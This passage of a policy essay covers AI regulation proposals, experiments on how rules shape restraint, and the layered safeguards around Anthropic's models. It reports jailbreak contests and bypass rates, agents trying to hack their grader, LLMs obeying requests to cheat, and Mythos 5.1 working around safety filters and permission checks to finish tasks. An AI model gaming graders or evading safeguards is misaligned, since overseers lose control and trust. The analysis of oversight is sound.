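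Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. These supervisors work for a public authority that the bank can't dismiss and that can order the bank to change its behaviour. An AI company that voluntarily invites an evaluator, by contrast, can later withdraw the evaluator's access. If the company also pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

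Evaluators may well be honest despite this. Some have reputations to protect, and a company that dismissed one would attract attention. But then safety again depends on the evaluator's character and the company's wish to look good, which an external limit is supposed to make unnecessary. A law could fix part of the problem by charging every developer a levy and having a public agency assign and pay the evaluators. Amodei's compulsory access would be a step in that direction because a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators, but it wouldn't settle who chooses them.

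### Caps on capability

On 30 November 2026, around the time of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), from The Next Web, describes a plan in which developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in stages. To pass each stage, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

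A cap needs a measurement that everyone accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a four-word sentence one word at a time and gives the actual words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave each actual word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. In general, if a model gives the N words of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

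Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Developers can measure it throughout training, and it falls fairly smoothly as they add compute, so they can roughly predict when a model will reach a limit. It also doesn't run out of difficult questions as a benchmark does.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward).

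The measurements in the previous section support his first objection. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of non-reasoning models. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to have come from training that makes models better at solving problems, not just at predicting text, and a perplexity cap could have allowed most of that progress.

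The test would also be fairly easy to game. A developer could leave the kind of text it uses out of the training data, or adjust the finished model to predict that text badly, while keeping the skills that matter. Inspectors could secretly change the test text, which would help against the first trick but only partly against the second.

Kaplan's last and most troubling objection is that the cap could make models more dangerous at a given level of capability. If companies couldn't improve prediction further, they would look for gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a high score. A model can learn to get a high score by cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program grading them.

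None of this rules out capability caps. A cap based on several measures, including tests of hacking and biology, would be harder to game than one based on a single number. But each added measure gives the companies something else to argue about, and it is already difficult for competing firms to agree on a single number. Anthropic's criticism could be self-interested, since it is a rival of OpenAI, but outsiders can check the argument about reinforcement learning themselves.

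A law could impose a cap without the companies' consent. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also create a federal department to oversee AI. It has not become law, but of the measures discussed here, it would most clearly stop a developer from building a dangerous capability.

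The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems already in use. A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, because the danger would already exist by the time anyone could prove that a system qualified. Legislators who want to act earlier have to ban something short of superintelligence, which will also catch some harmless systems. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is probably easier to define than superintelligence, but Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years for mundane tasks such as filtering training data, and legislators would still have to decide where such tasks end and self-improvement begins.

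### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer a regulator, or the rules it enforces, to their own advantage. Sacks accused Anthropic of it on X in October 2025, saying the company was spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people make this charge whenever Anthropic calls for regulation.

The suspicion is reasonable because compulsory testing costs a large company a smaller share of its income than it costs a newcomer, and a company that helps write the tests may write them to match what it already does. OpenAI's timing also shows how close developers are to the people who write the rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation the day after a presidential order on AI and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders.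 The plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues for deciding such questions through democratic processes and stresses what only the federal government can offer, such as classified intelligence.

But a self-interested company can still make a good proposal. The state laws that Anthropic supported put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare most newcomers. Amodei also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both positions and agrees with them. A company that wanted a lenient federal law would be more likely to ask for one that overrides state laws and shields companies that comply from liability.

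Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), New York's governor tempered the legislators' proposal under pressure from technology companies and others, which made the law lighter for the largest companies. There is better evidence for this kind of capture than for the kind Sacks warned of, which would produce rules too strict for small companies.

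### Slowing down while China continues

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same worry applies to his own plan. If American developers wait and Chinese developers don't, the American lead shrinks, and the developers who agreed to be careful may no longer be ahead.

His answer, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the United States can hold China back in other ways and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei supports three bills related to that aim. The American government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes as a first step toward cooperation.

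Lifland objects that the lead is far too short for the companies to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, which he thinks will take many years, not one or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

Parekh expected the latest restrictions on China to widen the American lead to nine months. Lifland estimated that the waiting period would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up much of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would exceed it. On these estimates, American companies could adopt the waiting period without China, but a slowdown of a year or more would need either an agreement with China or a much longer lead.

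Each month that American companies wait might shorten their lead by less than a month, because slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy through distillation. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would disappear if a Chinese company took the lead.

### Who could remove these limits

Even a rule that outsiders write and check may depend on politicians who want to remove it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House has since proposed a framework under which federal law would override state AI laws. It would create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National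 Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-made entry in a database of AI policy. Congress has not enacted the framework.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A court or Congress would have to act, so the state laws are more independent than the accord. Any signatory can abandon the accord without permission, and a president who wanted the companies to go faster could stop mentioning it.

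An official with federal power to block models could stop a reckless company, but could also punish one that had criticised the government or approve a friend's dangerous model. To try to prevent this, Amodei's June proposal would confine the power to four named risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. In his November outline, he again calls for a defined procedure. These safeguards would need courts and inspectors whom the official couldn't dismiss, so the design would depend on separate branches of government, as Madison's did.

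It matters whether a federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed or overrides state laws. When several states legislate, a company that persuades one to pass a weaker law still has to obey the others' laws. Illinois, for example, can require audits after California has dropped them. If a federal law overrode all the state laws, the company, or a president who agreed with it, would only have to persuade Congress.

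## Experiments on how rules affect people's own restraint

If Congress overrode the state AI laws, developers might not go back to behaving as they did before. A rule can change the people who live under it, and some of that change can remain after the rule is gone. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure this, mostly by paying people small sums to play games in which they earn more by being selfish or lying.

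### A fine for late parents

The best-known experiment took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child, and nothing in the contract mentioned a penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, describe how they counted late pick-ups for four weeks and then picked six centres at random to announce a fine. Parents who came ten minutes late or more had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The weekly counts give these averages:

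| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine yet | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the six centres with the fine, and it stayed high after they dropped it. Even in the last four weeks, though, parents collected roughly nine in ten of the 202 children there on time.

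Gneezy and Rustichini's leading explanation is about information and has little to do with conscience. Before the fine, a parent who was late too often risked an unknown response, perhaps the child's expulsion. Once the centres announced a small charge, parents could guess that nothing worse would happen, and they tested the guess over three or four weeks. Dropping the fine gave them no new reason to worry. The more popular explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers and came to see lateness as a service they were paying for. Lateness would have risen and stayed high under either explanation, so the counts don't show which is right.

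Both explanations suggest that low fines could backfire. A company that didn't know how California would respond to a safety failure might be more careful than one that knew a violation costs at most $1 million. However, Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

A French town later introduced a similar fine and got the opposite result. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began to fine parents who came late to any of its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, according to Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*. They point to three differences from Haifa. Parents had helped to design the fine. The town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and hardly mentioned money. The fine also rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the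 town could expel the child as a last resort.

The French evidence is weaker in one respect, because every centre introduced the fine, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. The town also started with far less lateness, about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. But the threat of expulsion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation well, because French parents couldn't conclude that a small charge was the worst that could happen.

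Other researchers have since presented the day-care situation to online workers as a written scenario. The workers said they would be late less often with a fine, and as often as before once it ended. Their answers gave very little sign that the fine had weakened any sense of duty. People are poor judges of what they would actually do, so this doesn't refute the Haifa result, but if fines generally destroyed conscience, the answers ought to have shown more sign of it.

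A fine works only through people's motives, so it can do more harm than good if it changes those motives for the worse. A filter, however, still blocks requests from people who have stopped caring. In the invented example of a billion users, crowding out had to multiply the number of attackers by about nine to cancel the filter's benefit, whereas lateness in Haifa rose by a factor of 2.3.

### The hidden costs of control

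In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a simpler rule than a fine: a compulsory minimum. They gave one student 120 points, any number of which the student could pass to a partner, who received double that number. Before the student decided, the partner chose whether to impose a minimum or leave the student free. Someone who cares only about money passes on as little as the rules allow, so with such a student the partner should always get more points by imposing a minimum.

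In one experiment, students gave less on average when their partner required a minimum. When the partner could require them to pass on at least 10 points, students passed on about 23 points if the partner left them free and 17.5 if the partner imposed the minimum. The minimum made students who would have given nothing give more, but others took it as a sign of distrust and gave less.

Later researchers confirmed this reaction but found it less damaging. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and records its outcome as mixed. They ran the experiment four more times with 476 students. Some students again gave less under control, but the minimum made selfish students give more, so a partner who imposed it generally lost little or nothing.

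In another variant, players first made an informal agreement. A minimum imposed on only one side again made that side less generous, but the effect disappeared when the same minimum applied to both. On this evidence, a requirement to admit evaluators would be easier to accept if it applied to every frontier developer than if it applied to a single company.

### When rules weaken restraint and when they strengthen it

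By 2012 there were enough experiments to look for a pattern. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty of them. They found crowding out more often than its opposite, crowding in, where a rule or payment makes people's own motives stronger. They proposed four ways in which an incentive can affect motives:

- People learn something about whoever imposes it. In one game an investor sends money to a trustee, the money grows, and the trustee decides how much to send back. When investors demanded most of the gain, trustees who faced no threat of a fine returned 60% of what they could have kept, and those who faced one returned 22%. When investors asked for half or less, the threat made little difference.
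- People take it as a hint about how to behave. German students playing employees worked less hard when employers could offer piece rates than when employers could only pay a fixed wage, apparently because piece rates set them thinking about their own earnings.
- It can spoil something people liked doing freely. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after they got a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40%.
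- People learn new habits under it. In a game with 98 Australian students, a compulsory contribution to a common fund raised contributions for the four rounds it lasted. After the experimenters removed it, students gave 20% less than they had at the start.

The Australian experiment resembles what might happen to AI companies if a federal law cancelled the state laws and put little in their place. A company that has learned to treat the legal minimum as its whole duty may do less after the minimum is removed than if there had never been one. This is a guess based on a classroom game, but the behavior of the Haifa parents gives it some support.

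Rules that strengthened restraint tended to come with a reason. Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002 after a large publicity campaign, and use of the bags fell by 94% within two weeks. Shoppers may have simply wanted to avoid paying the tax, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone's conscience had changed. Swiss voting gives cleaner evidence, because turnout fell when authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting but didn't rise when postal voting made it much easier to vote. People seem to have cared about the fine as a statement of civic duty.

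Who chooses the rule also matters. Mild sanctions had no significant effect on Swiss students' contributions to a common fund when experimenters imposed them, but worked much better when the students had voted for them. Some people also cooperate only if they can be sure that others will. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more when experimenters told them that non-contributors would be punished, even though the students themselves were exempt. The rule removed their fear of being the only one to cooperate, and the same fear keeps AI companies from slowing down alone.

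In a bribery experiment with 180 British students, participants played officials who could demand bribes from citizens. Auditing from above didn't reduce the number who demanded bribes, and it led those who did to ask for more. When citizens could also report officials, fewer officials took bribes. An AI law that relies on a yearly audit might likewise work better if employees and customers could report the company between audits.

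Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reject the conclusion that governments should use fewer fines. If a fine works less well than expected because people resent it, the harm it was meant to prevent is also larger than expected, and the right answer may be a bigger fine. They think the problem is mostly what people take a fine to mean, and that people resent a fine less when they can see that it serves a purpose they share.

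Two recent German experiments give conflicting evidence on how rules affect people's own restraint. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey that asked a representative sample of 3,306 Germans how far they agreed with adopting certain habits if the government recommended them, and if it enforced them. 63% agreed to keep their living room at 21°C or below if this was recommended, compared with 25% if it was enforced. People who described themselves as more altruistic were more averse to enforcement, as we would expect if enforcement crowds out goodwill, since they had more of it to lose.

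However, enforcement raised agreement among people who strongly believed that masks worked against Covid. Schmelz and Bowles caution that the belief may not be the cause, because people who dislike a rule may convince themselves that it is useless. Even so, regulators who want AI engineers to cooperate have a reason to show them that a required test finds real dangers.

While the survey relied on what people said about themselves, Eßer, in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, gave 2,600 people in Germany choices about fuel with real money at stake. Drawing their attention to the carbon price strengthened their own motivation on average. The two German results may differ because a price, unlike a ban, lets people carry on if they pay, but the methods differ too much for anyone to be sure.

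### Cooperation with and without punishment

The evidence so far concerns rules that damage restraint. Another group of experiments shows what happens to restraint when there is no rule.

In a public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens and can keep them or put them into a common fund. Each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the fund, whoever contributed it. A player who puts in a token therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

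1. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens.
2. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.
3. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44.

Careful AI development resembles a public goods game when everyone benefits from safety but each company bears the losses from its own delay. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing from the first round. Real players usually begin by contributing around half of what they have, then give less over the next several rounds. Much of the decline comes from people who are willing to give as long as others do. When they see someone taking advantage of them, they can retaliate only by giving nothing themselves.

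In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in one condition see what the others had contributed after each round and pay to reduce other players' earnings. Contributions fell to very low levels by the tenth round without this option, while groups that had it and stayed together reached almost complete cooperation.

Players punished even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher would never meet the offender again and had nothing to gain. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the punishment worked so well because offenders could see that the punisher wasn't after their money, and felt ashamed. In related experiments, players who could only express disapproval, with no effect on anyone's earnings, also got free riders to give more.

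The game gives some reason to expect voluntary pledges to decay. Gan reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which every lab is selfish, but in these experiments a few free riders were enough to start the decay among people who were mostly willing to cooperate. The game also shows how much a modest threat can achieve when people already want to behave well and need protection from those who don't.

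AI companies can criticise a reckless competitor in public, but they lack the players' power to fine it.

The results also vary widely between places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 groups around the world, mostly in different cities. When players could punish, students in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average, and students in Athens fewer than 6. In some cities, players often punished the people who had contributed most, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment or because they disliked being made to look bad. Generous players gave less after being punished.

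Punishment cost both the punisher and the punished money, so in many of these places players ended up poorer on average than when nobody could punish. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The power to punish therefore did a lot of good among people who shared a norm against free riding, but could do harm among others. Punishment and restraint looked like complements, in the sense used earlier for drivers and speed laws. An accord that lets signatories accuse each other of cheating might depend just as much on what they already expect of each other.

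### Honesty where rule-breaking is common

If people's restraint depends partly on the society around them, weak institutions may do damage beyond the offences they fail to stop. Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) looked for such damage in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*. They combined national data on corruption, tax evasion and political fraud into an index, and had 2,568 young people in 23 countries, mostly students, roll a die in private.

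Each participant rolled twice and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many units of money, and a 6 paid nothing. The researchers couldn't catch any individual lying, but they could compare the average claim with what chance would produce:

- Complete honesty gives an average of 2.5, since the six outcomes from 0 to 5 are equally likely.
- If everyone reports the better of the two rolls, the average is about 3.5.
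- If everyone claims the maximum, it is 5.

In countries where rule-breaking was common, participants claimed more. But few people anywhere lied as much as they could have. Many seem to have reported the better of their two rolls, which let them cheat a little and still think of themselves as honest. Most of these students were not entirely honest, but perfect secrecy did not make them act like Gyges, as it would have if Glaucon's second premise were true.

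Gächter and Schulz used the index for 2003, when the participants were too young to have caused the corruption it measured. That rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. It doesn't prove that weak institutions make people dishonest, because poverty, history or upbringing could affect both. But if the connection is causal, keeping institutions honest also helps preserve the personal restraint they depend on. Letting companies break AI rules without consequence would then do harm beyond the violations themselves, because new engineers would learn their habits in an industry where people didn't take the rules seriously.

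### A code of ethics for software developers

Professional codes are an easy way to try to strengthen restraint directly. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices. Some participants also received the code and were explicitly told to consider it. Their decisions did not differ noticeably from those of participants who hadn't received it.

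The experiment split 168 participants between groups, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. Reading a document for a few minutes is also unlike spending years in a profession that can expel members for breaking its code, as medicine can. But the experiment does show that a company can't expect much from handing out a document.

A message can work better if it addresses a specific decision. In the Australian game with the compulsory contribution, the experimenters also tried a single sentence saying that everyone would earn more if everyone contributed, and it greatly raised voluntary contributions. The sentence was about a choice the students were about to make, whereas readers of a general code have to work out how it applies to them.

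### Cheating through a machine

People who want something dishonest done have often needed help from someone who might refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how this changes when the helper is a machine. The main task was again to report die rolls for money, with higher numbers paying more.

When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to instruct a machine that would report for them. About three quarters stayed honest if they had to write out rules, such as which number to report for each roll, but between 12% and 16% stayed honest if they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating also rose when participants trained the machine by choosing examples for it to learn from. Whether people had chosen to delegate or had to made no difference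 to these effects.

This is probably because a rule such as "report a six whenever I roll a one" is plainly an instruction to lie, while someone who asks for more profit can leave the lying to the machine and avoid thinking about it. Likewise, a manager who tells an AI agent to raise sales may never have to decide whether to deceive a customer.

Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a large language model. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. Most human agents refused requests to cheat fully, while the models usually obeyed them.

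A subordinate's conscience can be an external limit on the boss, as with the support teams behind heavy weapons. A company that replaces staff with obedient AI agents loses that limit, even if everyone who remains is as honest as before. Developers can try to restore that limit by training models to refuse.

The researchers tried guardrails, meaning extra instructions to the model to behave ethically. General appeals to ethics did little. An explicit ban on cheating in that particular task, placed in the user's own message, worked best, but even this usually reduced the model's obedience to requests to cheat without ending it. This safeguard fails the test of independence because a user who wants to cheat will leave the ban out. Somebody would also have to foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each.

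The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models considerably, so the rates of obedience may be out of date. Tests of commercial safeguards give a better idea of what newer models refuse. The finding about goals is more likely to last, because it concerns what people are willing to ask for, and better refusals won't help if the user never asks for anything improper.

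### From students to companies and states

Nearly all of these experiments used small sums of money and students or online workers, who can behave very differently outside the laboratory. In one standard game, more than 60% of players give part of their money to an anonymous stranger, about a fifth of it on average. As Bowles and Polanía-Reyes observe, this doesn't show that most people would give a fifth of the cash in their wallet to someone on the street. Participants know that a researcher is watching, they usually can't talk to each other, and some of the games are designed to give them a chance to be generous.

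There is also evidence that behavior in these games reflects behavior outside them. Shrimp fishers in Brazil cut holes in their traps so that young shrimp can escape, though each fisher would catch more by making the holes small. Fishers who were more patient and more cooperative in a public goods game cut larger holes. A study of 49 groups of herders who managed forests in Ethiopia found that groups planted more trees and spent more time on patrol if they had more members who cooperated when others did.

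Fishers and herders manage a shared resource as individuals, though, while an AI company is an organisation with lawyers, investors and a competitor a few months behind. Crowding out may matter less there, because if a board already decides mainly by profit, there is little goodwill for a fine to weaken. The stronger worry is that engineers inside the company who used to feel responsible for a model's safety may come to think of it as the compliance department's job.

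In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days. The number of sick days firefighters claimed then rose from 6,432 in one year to 13,431 in the next. This was an angry labour dispute, not an experiment, but it shows that professionals can quickly withdraw goodwill when a rule implies that they were cheating.

Another limitation is that the experiments compare averages, while the worst dangers from AI may come from very few people. If none of 3,000 participants does something, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people would do it. Among a billion users, that could still mean nearly a million people. No experiment of ordinary size can show whether there are ten would-be mass murderers or ten thousand, let alone whether a new rule would make them more or less common.

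Experimenters can't recreate a government's fear that a rival will get a decisive weapon first. They can ask citizens whether they would approve of a nuclear strike in an invented crisis, which raises the imagined stakes, but those citizens don't have to give the order. Evidence of how governments behave when they hold such a weapon has to come from the historical record.

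## Tests and misuse reports on restrictions built into AI models

The older language models in the delegation experiments usually obeyed requests to cheat. Developers of the most capable models now add other safeguards to the model's own refusals. They filter requests, check who some of their customers are, and keep certain versions for approved users. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model that Anthropic sells under two sets of rules, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the restrictions.

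### Four layers around one model

Anthropic combines safety training, filters, access controls and later monitoring. Safety training changes the weights, so Fable and Mythos share its effects.

The filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a question that sets off the cybersecurity filter usually goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that sets off the biology filter goes to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model.

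A filter works only from the conversation, which often doesn't show what the user intends. Professional security testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, need much the same help as criminals. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it planned to block such work until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. Access controls are meant to solve this problem. Security teams and life scientists can apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for those it approves.

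Checks on users have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every customer after the American order of June 2026 because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Verifying an organisation also doesn't show that all its employees can be trusted.

For the last layer, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default and looks for patterns of misuse. Some business customers have arrangements under which Anthropic stores nothing. The company is building a way to run the monitoring on those customers' own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without this monitoring.

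Several imperfect layers can be much stronger than one. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three. If the same attempts get past every layer, the figure is still 10%. Anthropic made a similar argument when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it replied that the filters are separate from the model, so someone who overcomes the model's refusals still has to get past the filters. But the same company sets all the layers.

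### How Anthropic has changed the settings

Between June and September 2026 Anthropic changed its safeguards several times, in both directions.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with filters that block more harmless requests than on any earlier model | Tighter |
| 30 June | A new cybersecurity filter follows the US order | Tighter |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology questions go to a weaker model | Looser |
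| 1 September | Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities | Looser |

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented figures, suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly stops 3% blocks 4 more harmful requests and about 20,000 more harmless ones. The users behind those 20,000 requests can complain or move to a competitor, while the victims of the 4 harmful requests that only the stricter filter blocks may never learn that a filter could have helped them. A company therefore faces much more pressure to loosen a filter than to tighten it.

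The June order shows that a government can push in the opposite direction. But no law in force required an outside body to approve the August change described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), even though the change affected one of the most dangerous subjects.

Anthropic also judges how dangerous each model is, and so how much protection it needs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for the 5.2 models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what test result would have changed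 its conclusion.

Users can't always see a restriction. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June description of safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective for people developing competing models, without notifying them. The company estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to an Anthropic changelog, it later changed the safeguards to pass such requests to an Opus model. The original version may have had a safety purpose, but it also protected Anthropic from competitors, and customers had little chance of noticing it.

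During training there is a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards. Testers need something like it to measure what the model could do if misused. Neither trained refusals nor filters would stop an employee who misused that version, so the company would have to rely on its internal security and on other employees. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its restrictions.

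### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had restricted an earlier model of the same class to a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, participants found no universal bypass, only two that worked for particular, simpler tasks, according to SC Media. A private contest with 2,000 submissions produced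 none. Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

These are good results, but the public contest is better evidence about casual attackers than determined ones. SC Media reports an estimated 1,000 hours of total effort, an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Clymer and colleagues' method, which measures a safeguard by the time it takes to evade, would require a different test, such as having a few skilled people each keep trying for a month.

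The government issued its June order three days after the launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker public models could do the same things. Its new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This second opinion is valuable, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

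Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends partly on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If every public model can find a flaw in a program, a bypass that lets Fable find it too scores zero.

This is a sensible way to measure how much harm one bypass adds, but it is less suitable for deciding what the whole industry should allow. Suppose three companies each block a dangerous ability, and one of them relaxes its rules or publishes its weights. The other two can then say that unlocking the ability in their own models adds no harm, and they have less reason to fix the bypass. Over time, the overall danger could rise a lot without any single bypass scoring high.

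The model's own refusals have improved less steadily than the filters. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Extra safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved its answers in both cases. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself.

Testers at the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). However, the time they needed to find a universal bypass rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The *International AI Safety Report* from the same year estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time within ten tries, but at something easier than a universal bypass. If each try had the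 same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and attackers given 30 tries would succeed about seven times out of eight.

AI models, like people, sometimes get around safeguards. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, usually to finish a task the user had set. The company counted such cases in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than 100 per million.

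### What bans reveal about users

Unlike tests, which measure what attackers could do, misuse reports describe what some users have done. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, from the news site The Record, describes both campaigns.

The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, where the local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread so far that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

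The operators still did much of the work by traditional means, such as setting up a front organisation and persuading editors to take their articles, but ChatGPT made the writing easier. Most requests for a news article or an official-looking letter are innocent, so a filter strict enough to stop these campaigns would also stop many journalists and office workers. A company is more likely to catch the people running such campaigns by studying how a group of accounts behaves over time.

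The report shows that state-linked groups with few scruples use commercial AI. It can't show how common they are, because a company can ban only the people it catches. Let N be the number of accounts, m the share that misuse the service and d the share of those that the company detects. If it never bans anyone by mistake, the number of bans is

N × m × d.

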